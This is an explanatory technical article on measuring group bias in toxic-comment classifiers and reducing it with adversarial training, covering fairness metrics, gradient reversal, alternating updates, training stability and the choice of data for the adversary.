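# Adversarial training to reduce group bias in toxic comment classifiers, and its cost in accuracy

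## Why toxicity classifiers treat groups differently, and how the difference is measured

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely an online comment is to be toxic, which usually means rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. Websites can use this estimate to remove comments automatically or to decide which ones a human moderator should look at first. Classifiers for hate speech and abusive language do much the same job.

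Toxicity classifiers make more mistakes on comments by or about some groups of people than others. A harmless comment is more likely to get a high toxicity score if it mentions gay people or Muslims, or if its writer uses African American English (AAE), a dialect common among Black Americans, instead of Standard American English (SAE). *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports that a baseline model rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%, though neither sentence insults anyone.

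One remedy is adversarial training. Developers add a second output network, the adversary, which is trained to predict the group from the classifier's internal representation of the comment, and they train the rest of the model to make the adversary fail. The name can be confusing because machine-learning researchers also use it for training a model on examples that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Garg and colleagues use the term in that security sense, whereas Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, use it for the fairness technique, in which the adversary is part of the model during training and does not alter the text.

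### Where the bias comes from

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, trained neural networks on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave sentences like "I am a gay man" unreasonably high toxicity scores. The main cause was that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the test set were toxic, so by Bayes' rule roughly 0.096 × 3 / 0.5, or 58%, of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A model that labeled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would therefore usually be right, even though it would mislabel all the harmless ones.

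The imbalance varied a lot between terms. "Homosexual" was four times as common in toxic comments as overall and "queer" five times, but "black" was barely over-represented (0.7% against 0.6%) and "atheist" not at all. The networks could in principle have learned to use the context around these words. According to Dixon and colleagues, they did not because the data held too few harmless examples for ignoring context to increase the training error.

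Under this explanation, all the labels can be correct, because people use "gay" as an insult on talk pages and annotators were right to mark those comments as toxic. With dialect, however, the labels themselves may be wrong.

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. They estimated how likely each tweet was to be in African American English (AAE), and this estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in one set (r = 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (r = 0.35). They then trained a classifier on each set and measured false positives, meaning tweets that the classifier labelled offensive or abusive but the annotators had not. The first classifier labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of the non-offensive tweets in white-aligned English. The second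 labelled 26.0% of the non-abusive AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of the non-abusive tweets in white-aligned English.

The first of those classifiers was more accurate on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones (94.3% against 87.5%). Annotators had labelled over three-quarters of the whole dataset offensive, and AAE tweets more often than the rest, so a classifier could score well by labelling almost everything offensive. Comparing accuracy by group can therefore be misleading about which group a classifier treats worse.

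To find out how much the annotators contributed, Sap and colleagues collected five new ratings for each of 1,351 tweets in each of three conditions. Workers said whether a tweet could offend anyone, scored as 0 for no, 0.5 for maybe and 1 for yes. AAE tweets averaged 0.55 when workers saw only the text. The average fell to 0.44 both when workers also saw which dialect the tweet was in and when the instructions asked them to consider the writer's likely race. Ratings of whether the tweet offended the workers themselves changed less, and only the prompt about race made a significant difference (0.33 to 0.25).

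The true value may differ from 0.44, since some workers may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. Another reason for caution is that three-quarters of the workers who rated the tweets were white. But the experiment shows that the label depends on something other than the words in the tweet. It also depends on who does the labelling. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of work on automated moderation, cites a 2022 finding that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

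The pattern extends beyond two datasets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-based classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and ran them all on tweets by people who mostly write in AAE or mostly in SAE. One classifier flagged 17.3% of the AAE writers' tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the SAE writers' tweets. Another flagged 17.8% and 8.0% as abusive. The SAE rate was higher in only one comparison, for a "racism" class that the classifier hardly ever used. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the study could measure how often each group was flagged but not how often the flags were wrong. Some of the gap could come from differences in how often the two groups swear. Davidson and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only tweets that contained the same slur or swear word,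 and in most cases the gap shrank but remained.

These findings concern two kinds of protected attribute (a group property that should not sway the decision): the group that a comment *mentions* and the group that its *writer* belongs to. The two can differ, since a straight person can write about gay people. A reader can see from the text which group a comment mentions, so Dixon and colleagues, who knew nothing about the commenters, studied mentions. The writer's own group is usually unrecorded, so researchers infer it, most often using dialect as a stand-in for race. Dialect is a rough stand-in because many African Americans do not write in African American English (AAE), and some people who do are not African American.

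The distinction also affects how reliable the measurements are. If annotators wrongly mark a harmless AAE tweet as abusive and the classifier flags it, the evaluation counts the flag as correct. Error rates computed against such labels can therefore understate dialect bias, and removing that bias can look like a loss of accuracy. This is less of a concern for identity mentions, though it can still happen. Reclaimed slurs involve both attributes, because the same word can be friendly from a member of the group and offensive from an outsider.

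### The datasets

Five collections of text account for much of the research on the adversarial remedy.

- Civil Comments, often called the Jigsaw data, holds 1,804,875 comments from online comment forums, 8% of them toxic. Crowdworkers also marked which identities were mentioned in 450,000 of them. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, introduced it.
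- The Davidson tweets, which an overlapping team published in 2017, are 24,783 tweets containing terms from an online lexicon of hate speech. Crowdworkers labelled each as hate speech, offensive or neither.
- The Founta tweets (2018) number about 100,000, with the labels hateful, abusive, spam and normal. The collectors started from a random sample and then added likely abuse, so harmless tweets are much more common than in the Davidson set.
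- The Blodgett dialect corpus (2016) has 59.2 million tweets and no toxicity labels. Its makers matched tweets' locations to US census data, learned which words go with which population, and gave each tweet a probability of being in AAE. Researchers commonly count a tweet as AAE above 80%.
- The multilingual Twitter corpus of Huang and colleagues (2020) covers hate speech in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with estimates of each writer's age, gender, country and race or ethnicity.

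A group's base rate is the share of comments mentioning it that are labeled toxic. Base rates differ widely in Civil Comments, from 28.4% for homosexual people and 21.3% for transgender people to 15.0% for men and 13.7% for women.

### Measuring the difference

Suppose a classifier sorts 2,000 comments, of which 1,000 mention group A and 1,000 mention group B. The numbers are invented.

| | A, toxic | A, not toxic | B, toxic | B, not toxic |
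| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier flags | 240 | 140 | 80 | 45 |
| Classifier passes | 60 | 560 | 20 | 855 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 100 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. It is 80% for both groups (240/300 for A and 80/100 for B). The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier flags. It is 20% for A (140/700) and 5% for B (45/900). An error-rate gap is the difference between groups in either rate. Here the gap is zero for true positives and 15 percentage points for false positives, so the classifier is four times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment about group A as one about group B.

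Three fairness criteria use these numbers. In their definitions, Ŷ = 1 means the classifier flags a comment, Y = 1 means the comment is toxic, and G is the group.

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The classifier flags the same share of each group's comments.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). The true positive rates match.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity holds, and P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B) as well, so that the false positive rates also match.

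The classifier in the table satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds. It also fails demographic parity, since it flags 38% of the comments about A and 12.5% of those about B. If its developers lowered the false positive rate for A to 5%, equalized odds would hold, but the classifier would still flag 27.5% of the comments about A because a larger share of them is toxic. Even a perfect classifier would flag 30% of the comments about A and 10% of those about B, so enforcing demographic parity can reduce accuracy.

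Papers define "equal opportunity" differently. Borkan and colleagues use it to mean equal true positive rates, as above, while Sap and colleagues say that unequal *false* positive rates violate it. The second usage is defensible if the opportunity is to have a harmless post left alone. Because the definitions differ, a claim of equal opportunity is worth checking against the actual rates.

With more than two groups, there are several gaps to combine. Dixon and colleagues add up the absolute differences between the overall false positive rate and the rate for each identity term. They do the same for false negatives (toxic comments that the classifier misses). The sum grows with the number of terms, so two results are comparable only if they use the same list of terms.

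All of these measures depend on the threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a comment. Borkan and colleagues proposed alternatives that need no threshold. They are based on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. The most useful version for false positives is BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative"), which compares non-toxic comments that mention a group with toxic comments that do not. A low value means that harmless comments about the group often score higher than toxic comments that do not mention it. BNSP AUC compares toxic comments that mention the group with non-toxic comments that do not, to detect missed abuse against the group. Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the group.

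Garg and colleagues instead measure how much a classifier's score changes, on average, when one identity word in a comment is swapped for another. This directly tests cases like the "gay"/"straight" example, and a classifier can pass it while failing equalized odds, or the reverse. The swap is not always a fair test, though. "That's so gay" is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not, so the two scores should differ.

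### Current classifiers

Most of the evidence above comes from older models. On the whole, newer models still treat groups differently, but the results for mentions of a group differ from those for dialect.

Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, on 160,000 Civil Comments. The model misclassified 5.35% of test comments overall, but its error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for comments mentioning white people than for comments mentioning no identity. The gap was 16.7 points for Black people and 16.5 points for gay or lesbian people. The gap for white people shows that the mechanism depends on word counts and does not affect only minorities. These error rates combine false alarms with missed abuse, but BPSN AUC was between 0.76 and 0.80 for the three groups, against an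 overall AUC of 0.94, which suggests that false alarms make up a large part of the errors. The groups are small, with 129 to 276 test comments each.

Switching to a large language model (LLM) does not by itself remove the disparity between groups. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared a fine-tuned BERT, an older kind of language model, with Qwen3-4B, a small LLM that was simply asked whether a comment was hate speech. The paper measured how far each group's false positive rate was from the average, then added up these differences. The total across Christians, Muslims and Jews was 5.77 for BERT and 21.07 for the LLM. The total across racial groups was 0.50 for BERT and 7.13 for the LLM. Neither model showed much disparity by gender.

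Real comments about different groups, however, differ in more than the identity word, so a gap on real comments may come from what people tend to say about a group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed that difference by giving four LLMs 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven groups. The gaps in false positives largely vanished. GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the four, had wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people in the full test suite and at most 3.6% for any other group. On identical sentences, its excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Most of the original errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups.

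With the control in place, two of the models still missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 points. Measuring only false positives would have hidden this larger problem. I think the false-positive result is good evidence that an identity word alone no longer triggers these LLMs the way "gay" triggered the 2018 model. It is weaker evidence about ordinary comments, because they are longer and messier than templates and because only 96 of the templates were harmless.

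For dialect, the matched test gives the opposite result. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote each of 20 messages in both AAE and SAE, keeping the content the same, and asked 19 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether each version was toxic. Eighteen of the 19 labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all the models was 9.1 percentage points. The sample is small, but because the content of each pair is the same, the gap can't be explained by the two groups saying different things, which was the objection to the earlier comparisons of AAE and SAE writers.

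## How the adversarial head is built and trained

Adversarial training changes how developers train a toxicity classifier, but not how a website uses it. During training the model has three parts:

- The encoder turns the text of a comment into a list of numbers, the representation.
- The main head turns the representation into a probability that the comment is toxic.
- The adversary turns the same representation into a probability that the comment belongs to the group, for example that it mentions Muslims or that its writer uses AAE.

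After training, developers remove the adversary and keep the encoder and main head. The resulting classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one and doesn't need group labels for the comments it scores.

The adversary works on the representation because that is the main head's only input. If the representation carries no information about the group, the toxicity scores can't carry any either.

The encoder and both heads can be standard neural networks. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) encoded tweets with a one-layer LSTM, a network that reads words in order and keeps a running summary. Their main head and adversary were small networks with one hidden layer each. The method can use any encoder that gradient descent can train, including a pretrained language model such as the DistilBERT model that Surana fine-tuned.

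### The joint objective

Each head has a loss, a number that shrinks as its predictions improve. Both heads usually use the logistic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the head gave the correct answer. If the main head gives a harmless comment an 88% chance of being toxic, its loss is 2.12, whereas at 12% the loss would be 0.13.

Write L_tox for the main head's average loss and L_grp for the adversary's. The joint objective is

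J = L_tox − λ · L_grp

Training adjusts the encoder and the main head to minimize J, and the adversary to maximize it. Because L_grp has a minus sign in J, J rises as the adversary improves. The encoder therefore learns both to help the main head and to hinder the adversary, and the adversary weight λ sets how much weight hindering the adversary gets. At λ = 0 the adversary has no effect on the encoder, and the model is an ordinary classifier.

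The solution is a saddle point of J, where neither the adversary nor the rest of the model can improve its own objective by changing alone, but training is not guaranteed to find one.

### One training step

Gradient descent lowers a loss by computing how fast the loss rises with each parameter (the gradient) and moving every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. Deep-learning software normally does this for one loss across the whole model. That doesn't fit the joint objective, because the adversary's updates must lower L_grp while the encoder's updates must raise it.

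The usual solution is the gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced. It sits between the encoder and the adversary. On the way forward it passes the representation through unchanged, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ. Developers can then add the two losses and run ordinary gradient descent:

```
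for each batch of comments x, toxicity labels y, group labels z:
    h        = encoder(x)
    loss_tox = logistic_loss(main_head(h), y)
    loss_grp = logistic_loss(adversary(reverse(h)), z)
    compute the gradients of loss_tox + loss_grp
    move encoder, main_head and adversary one step downhill

reverse(h):
    forward:  return h
    backward: return -λ × (incoming gradient)
```

With μ for the learning rate (the size of a step), the loop makes these three updates:

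- main head: θ_M ← θ_M − μ · ∂L_tox/∂θ_M
- adversary: θ_A ← θ_A − μ · ∂L_grp/∂θ_A
- encoder: θ_E ← θ_E − μ · (∂L_tox/∂θ_E − λ · ∂L_grp/∂θ_E)

J subtracts one loss from the other, but the pseudocode adds them because the layer already supplies the minus sign. If a developer also writes the minus sign into the loss, the training does the opposite of what was intended, and the adversary learns to be wrong while the encoder learns to expose the group. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), the longer journal version of the method, prints a combined objective that includes both reversals, though its update rules are correct.

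The two papers also differ in that λ affects only the encoder in the earlier one, but multiplies the adversary's loss in the later one and so scales the adversary's own steps too. With plain gradient descent, a λ of 0.1 then makes the adversary learn ten times more slowly. A value of λ from one implementation may therefore behave differently in another.

The two losses can be computed on different comments. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, trained each head on a separate stream of examples, so that data without group labels could still train the main head. This suits Civil Comments, where only about a quarter of the comments have identity labels.

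### A worked example

Suppose a comment belongs to the group and its representation is two numbers, (1, 2). The main head's weights are (1, 0.5) and the adversary's are (0, 1). The adversary uses only the second number, which we will call the group feature. Let λ be 0.5.

Each head multiplies the representation by its weights and adds up the results. The main head gets a score of 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the adversary gets 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2. The logistic function turns each score into a probability, so the model predicts an 88% chance that the comment is toxic and an 88% chance that it belongs to the group.

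For a logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the representation is the prediction error (the predicted probability minus the true label, 0 or 1) times the head's weights. If the comment is not toxic, the main head's error is 0.88 and its gradient is 0.88 × (1, 0.5) = (0.88, 0.44). If the comment is toxic, the error is −0.12 and the gradient is (−0.12, −0.06). The adversary's error is −0.12 in both cases because the comment belongs to the group. Its gradient is (0, −0.12), which the reversal layer multiplies by −0.5 to give (0, 0.06).

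| | If the comment is non-toxic | If the comment is toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the main head | (0.88, 0.44) | (−0.12, −0.06) |
| From the adversary, reversed | (0, 0.06) | (0, 0.06) |
| Total reaching the encoder | (0.88, 0.50) | (−0.12, 0) |

Descent moves against the gradient, so a positive entry pushes a feature down. On the non-toxic comment, both losses push the group feature down. Lowering it correctly makes the comment look less toxic and also makes the group harder to predict.

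On the toxic comment, the two pushes conflict. The main head puts positive weight on the group feature, so raising that feature would bring the toxicity score closer to the truth, but it would also help the adversary. In this example, the two pushes cancel and the group feature doesn't change. This conflict causes the trade-off between accuracy and removing group information, which arises whenever the group feature helps to predict toxicity.

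The total is exactly zero only because of the numbers chosen. At λ = 0.1 the total on the group feature would be about −0.05, so training on the toxic comment would still raise the feature. At λ = 1 the total would be +0.06, and training would lower the feature even though this makes the toxicity score worse.

For a comment outside the group with the same representation, the adversary's error would be +0.88 and the reversed gradient would be (0, −0.44), which pushes the group feature up. The adversary's term therefore pushes the feature down for comments from the group and up for all others until the two sets overlap, rather than simply shrinking it.

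The same step also updates the heads. With a learning rate of 0.1, the adversary's weights go from (0, 1) to about (0.01, 1.02), so it detects the group slightly better, while the encoder makes the group slightly harder to detect. Much of the difficulty of adversarial training comes from keeping these two processes in balance.

### Where the method comes from

Ganin and Lempitsky developed gradient reversal for domain adaptation, which means training a model on one kind of data so that it works on another. They had labeled images from one source, such as computer-generated house numbers, and unlabeled images from another, such as photographs of real ones. Their adversary predicted which source an image came from. Training the model to make the adversary fail raised accuracy on the photographs from 86.7% to 90.5%, compared with 92.4% for a model trained on labeled photographs. The method did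 not improve accuracy when the model was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers.

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the idea to fairness by having the adversary predict a protected attribute instead of a data source. They tested it on census and hospital records, not text. They trace the general approach of training a representation against a predictor to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991.

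They also proved a link between the adversary and demographic parity, which the previous section's invented example illustrates. The classifier flagged 38% of 1,000 comments about group A and 12.5% of 1,000 comments about group B. Someone who saw only the flags could guess "A" for each flagged comment and "B" for the rest, and would be right for 380 + 875 = 1,255 of the 2,000 comments, or 62.75%. When the groups are the same size, the gap in flagging rates is always twice the amount by which this accuracy exceeds 50%. So if no adversary can beat 50% accuracy on a representation, any main head that uses the representation must flag both groups at the same rate.

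The guarantee depends on the best possible adversary, and the one used in training may be much weaker. The adversary must also be at least as flexible as the main head. Otherwise the main head could use group information in ways the adversary can't detect. Ganin and colleagues state the same requirement for domain adaptation.

An encoder trained only to defeat the adversary could succeed by producing the same representation for every comment, but the main head would then be unable to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Training the encoder on the main head's loss as well prevents this. Edwards and Storkey's method can also include a third loss, which rewards a representation from which another network can reconstruct the input. They suggest dropping this loss when the representation isn't needed for other tasks, as is normally the case for a toxicity classifier.

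### Gradient reversal or alternating updates

Gradient reversal is the simplest version to build. It needs one extra layer, one optimizer and one pass through the model per batch. Its weakness is that the reversed gradient shrinks as the adversary's error falls, so it is smallest when there is the most group information to remove. In the worked example, the adversary gave the right group a probability of 88%, and the encoder received a reversed gradient of only 0.06.

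Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, compare this with two other losses for the encoder. One swaps the labels, so that the encoder trains as if the correct answer were the opposite group. The other rewards the encoder when the adversary's output is close to 50/50. Continuing the worked example with λ = 0.5, the gradient on the group feature depends as follows on how likely the adversary thinks the correct group is:

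| Adversary's probability for the correct group | Gradient reversal | Swapped labels | 50/50 target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.06 | −0.19 |

Swapping the labels pushes the encoder strongly when the adversary is right, but it keeps pushing after the adversary has dropped to chance, until the adversary is confidently wrong. The adversary can then become right again by flipping its predictions, because the encoder's output still contains the information it needs. Tzeng and colleagues warn that this makes training oscillate. Gradient reversal overshoots in the same way, as the bottom row shows. Only the 50/50 target stops pushing at chance and pushes back if the encoder goes too far.

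The difference may be smaller in practice than it appears in the table. Ganin and Lempitsky also tried swapped labels and saw no significant improvement over gradient reversal.

The 50/50 target gives the encoder and the adversary separate losses, so developers usually train them in turn. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, set out a full procedure:

1. Train the encoder and the main head alone until they stop improving.
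2. Freeze them and train an adversary on the finished representation.
3. Freeze the adversary. Train the encoder and the main head to predict the correct label while pushing the adversary's output towards equal probabilities.
4. Return to step 2 with a new adversary, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Kumar and colleagues added a new adversary in each round because a single one was not enough. After step 3 its output was uniform, as intended, but when they trained it again, it recovered the hidden information accurately. The encoder had kept the information but encoded it differently. They therefore kept all the earlier adversaries and picked one at random for each update in step 3, so that the encoder could not just return to an earlier encoding.

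The task was to identify a writer's native language from English text. An ordinary classifier relies on topic, guessing for example that anyone who mentions Sweden is a native Swedish speaker, so the adversary was trained to predict the topic. On essays by speakers of 11 languages, gradient reversal reached only 12.7% accuracy, where random guessing gives 9%. The alternating procedure reached 61.9%, about the same as a model with no adversary (62.0%), and did better than that model on essay questions absent from training (60.4% against 58.3%).

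This is weaker evidence about toxicity classifiers than it seems. Kumar and colleagues say that gradient reversal works well for simple categories such as binary gender, but their adversary had to predict a whole distribution over topics. They report gradient reversal results for only one value of λ, 0.2. The two systems also differed in several ways, including the pretraining and the number of adversaries, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. Elazar and Goldberg used gradient reversal against binary labels for race, gender and age, and their classifiers did not collapse at ordinary values of λ.

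The alternating procedure did not always help. On a second dataset of Reddit posts, the model trained this way scored lower than the model with no adversary, both on forums like those in the training data (48.8% versus 52.5%) and on other forums (22.9% versus 25.7%).

For a single yes-or-no group label, gradient reversal is a reasonable first attempt because it is easy to try. Alternating updates are better if the adversary quickly becomes accurate and the encoder stops responding. They also start from a working classifier, which makes it easy to see how much accuracy is lost in each round. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses alternating updates for a hate speech classifier, with a weight to balance the two losses. One precaution is to give the adversary equal numbers of comments from inside and outside the group. If only a tenth of the comments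 belong to the group, an adversary with no information should predict a 10% chance of membership, so 50/50 is the wrong target.

### An adversary that reads only the prediction

Both versions are meant to remove group information from the representation, which is more than fairness strictly requires, because the main head might not use all of that information. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) instead connects the adversary to the classifier's output. The adversary receives the toxicity probability rather than the final yes-or-no decision, because gradients cannot flow back through that decision.

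What else the adversary sees determines the fairness criterion:

- If it sees only the prediction, making it fail enforces demographic parity. The predictions must say nothing about the group.
- If it sees the prediction and the true label, making it fail enforces equalized odds. The predictions must say nothing about the group beyond what the true label already reveals.

The second setting changes how low the adversary's accuracy must fall to count as failure. In the invented example from the previous section, 300 of the 400 toxic comments were about group A and 900 of the 1,600 non-toxic ones were about group B. An adversary that knew the true labels could guess the group correctly 60% of the time without looking at the classifier's predictions. The classifier has succeeded when the adversary does no better than that, and pushing the adversary's accuracy down to 50% would be a mistake.

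Zhang and colleagues also changed the classifier's update. Let g be the gradient of the classifier's own loss and a the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the classifier's parameters. The classifier then moves against

g − proj_a(g) − α · a

where α plays the role of λ, and proj_a(g) is the part of g that lies along a. The last term works against the adversary, as gradient reversal does. The projection is new. Improving the toxicity predictions can help the adversary as a side effect, and if α is small this help can outweigh the last term. Removing the part of g that lies along a prevents that.

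Applying the rule to the representation in the worked example, with α = 0.5, shows what the projection does. (Zhang and colleagues apply it to the classifier's parameters, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| | If the comment is non-toxic | If the comment is toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | (0.88, 0.44) | (−0.12, −0.06) |
| Gradient reversal | (0.88, 0.50) | (−0.12, 0) |
| With the projection | (0.88, 0.06) | (−0.12, 0.06) |

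On the toxic comment, the main head's loss can no longer keep the group feature high, so the feature falls. On the non-toxic comment, the main head's loss was already working against the adversary, and the projection removes most of that effect too, because the formula removes everything along a, whether it helps or hurts the adversary. The toxicity loss then has no influence on the group feature, and α alone determines how fast the feature changes.

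The projection also requires batches of more than one comment. When the adversary's input is a single number, the toxicity gradient and the adversary's gradient for any one comment are multiples of the same vector, so the projection would remove the whole toxicity gradient. Averaged over a batch, the two gradients point in different directions.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the method meets the chosen criterion if training converges and even the best possible adversary gains nothing from seeing the classifier's prediction. Demographic parity requires the prediction to be independent of group, and any dependence would let the best adversary predict the group better than one that ignores the classifier's prediction. They acknowledge that their proof about what happens at convergence assumes loss functions of a shape that neural networks rarely have, so it offers little assurance about a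 particular training run.

They tested equalized odds on census data, using a simple model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the gaps between women and men nearly closed:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

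The model achieved much of this equality by making more mistakes. Its false positive rate for women more than doubled, and it missed more of the high-earning men. The only large improvement was in the false positive rate for men. A toxicity classifier could likewise close its gap by flagging more harmless comments about other groups, so the rates for each group are worth reporting alongside the gap.

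An adversary on the prediction can be tiny, because it takes only one or two numbers as input, and it targets a named fairness criterion. It also lets the representation keep the information that a comment mentions Muslims, which the main head may need in order to recognize abuse of Muslims. However, it makes only that main head fair. If developers later train a new head on the same encoder, the bias can return, whereas a representation without group information would protect any head. Beutel and colleagues write that unbiased representations appear to be the stronger condition and may reduce accuracy more.

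### Keeping the training stable

All three variants are harder to train than an ordinary classifier. Zhang and colleagues call their method "hard to get right and often touchy". Often, either the adversary or the encoder becomes too strong for the other. Edwards and Storkey explain that the encoder gets weak gradients from an adversary that is too good and uninformative ones from an adversary that is too poor. They tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy was above a limit such as 90%, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy was below a limit such as 60%, which sometimes improved the results.

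Another approach is to introduce the adversary gradually. Early in training, its predictions and gradients are close to random. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised λ from 0 to 1 with the formula λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the completed share of training. This gives 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point. They did not tune the formula, so it is only a starting point.

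Zhang and colleagues also increased the adversary's weight, α, during training. Without this, their models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to their goal of equalized odds. They set α to the square root of the number of steps so far and made the learning rate inversely proportional to the number of steps, so that the product of the two still shrank towards zero.

The documentation for software libraries that implement this method gives similar advice. For AllenNLP's *adversarial_bias_mitigator*, which wraps an existing text model, it recommends small steps for both networks and small initial weights for the adversary. It also suggests raising the adversary's learning rate if the classifier too easily prevents it from predicting the group. Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* documentation warns that overtraining the adversary can make the gradients vanish, which calls for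 a lower learning rate instead. Developers can tell which problem they have from the adversary's accuracy during training.

Fairlearn's examples, which predict income from census data with demographic parity as the goal, also show how much tuning can matter. After a first run with fixed settings, the model assigned women and men to the same income class at rates that differed by 49 percentage points. Raising α and lowering the learning rate during training, along with using a larger network, cut the difference to 13 points at 80% accuracy, still well above the 3 points at which training was set to stop early. The stopping rule also requires the model to assign between 1% and 99% of people to the class, because a model that gives everyone the same answer satisfies demographic parity.

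## Choosing what the adversary predicts and which comments it sees

The adversary trains on its own set of comments, whose group is known. Developers choose which group attribute it predicts, which comments it trains on, and whether it also receives the toxicity labels. These choices determine which fairness criterion the training works towards, even if the networks and λ stay the same.

The adversary usually predicts one yes-or-no attribute, such as whether a comment mentions Muslims or whether a tweet is in AAE. It can also predict an attribute with more than two values, and developers can train adversaries at several levels of identity at once, as a later section describes. The choice of which comments the adversary sees is easier to overlook.

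### All comments or only harmless ones

Beutel and colleagues explain the choice of comments using the example of a model that predicts whether content is dangerous and should not be influenced by its topic.

If the adversary trains on all comments, the encoder learns to remove group information from all of their representations. When this succeeds, the main head flags the same share of each group's comments, which is demographic parity. But if the groups differ in how many of their comments are toxic, as a share of the total, even a perfect classifier violates demographic parity, so training would penalize it.

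Training the adversary only on non-toxic comments avoids this problem. A perfect classifier flags none of these comments, so its flags give the adversary no information about the group. In the invented example from the first section, the classifier flagged 20% of the non-toxic comments about group A and 5% of those about group B, and the adversary can use this difference to predict the group. Training therefore penalizes the gap in false positive rates but not the difference in base rates. If the representations of non-toxic comments carry no information about the group, the two groups' scores have the same distribution, so their false positive rates match at every threshold.

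This choice also lets the model use slurs as evidence of toxicity. A slur against Muslims reveals which group a comment is about, but it appears mostly in toxic comments, which the adversary never trains on. The encoder can therefore keep information about the slur in the representation with little penalty from the adversary. Reclaimed slurs are an exception because they also appear in harmless comments, and more often in some groups' comments than in others'.

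An adversary that trains only on toxic comments pushes the classifier towards equal true positive rates, which means catching the same share of the toxic comments aimed at each group.

Beutel and colleagues introduce Y as the label for dangerous content but then write Y = 1 for content that is *not* dangerous, so training the adversary on Y = 1 means training it on harmless content. A developer who followed the same rule with the usual coding, in which 1 means toxic, would train the adversary on toxic comments and equalize true positive rates instead of false positive rates.

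Restricting the adversary to harmless comments has two weaknesses when the attribute is dialect. If annotators wrongly marked harmless AAE tweets as abusive, those tweets drop out of the adversary's data, although they most need protection. Very few tweets may also remain. Xia and colleagues found that 97% of the AAE tweets in their Davidson test set were labeled toxic, which left 49 labeled harmless. In the Founta test set, 71% were labeled toxic.

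### How much data, and in what proportions

Beutel and colleagues tested their argument on census data, with a small network that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The protected attribute was gender, and two-thirds of the people were men. Without an adversary, the network's accuracy was 0.8233. The shares of men and women it classified as high earners differed by 19.1 percentage points. Its accuracy differed between the sexes by 10.8 points among low earners and by 5.9 points among high earners.

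They then added an adversary and varied its data in three ways, averaging ten runs for each setting:

- **Income.** An adversary trained on high earners did most to close the gap among high earners, and one trained on low earners did most for low earners, as the argument predicts. Using both groups improved all three measures.
- **Gender balance.** Equal numbers of men and women made the results much more consistent from run to run than a sample with the natural proportions. Balancing also improved fairness more on every measure, and cost more accuracy.
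- **Size.** The standard set had 2,000 people. In most cases 500, or 1.5% of the training data, already had a significant effect.

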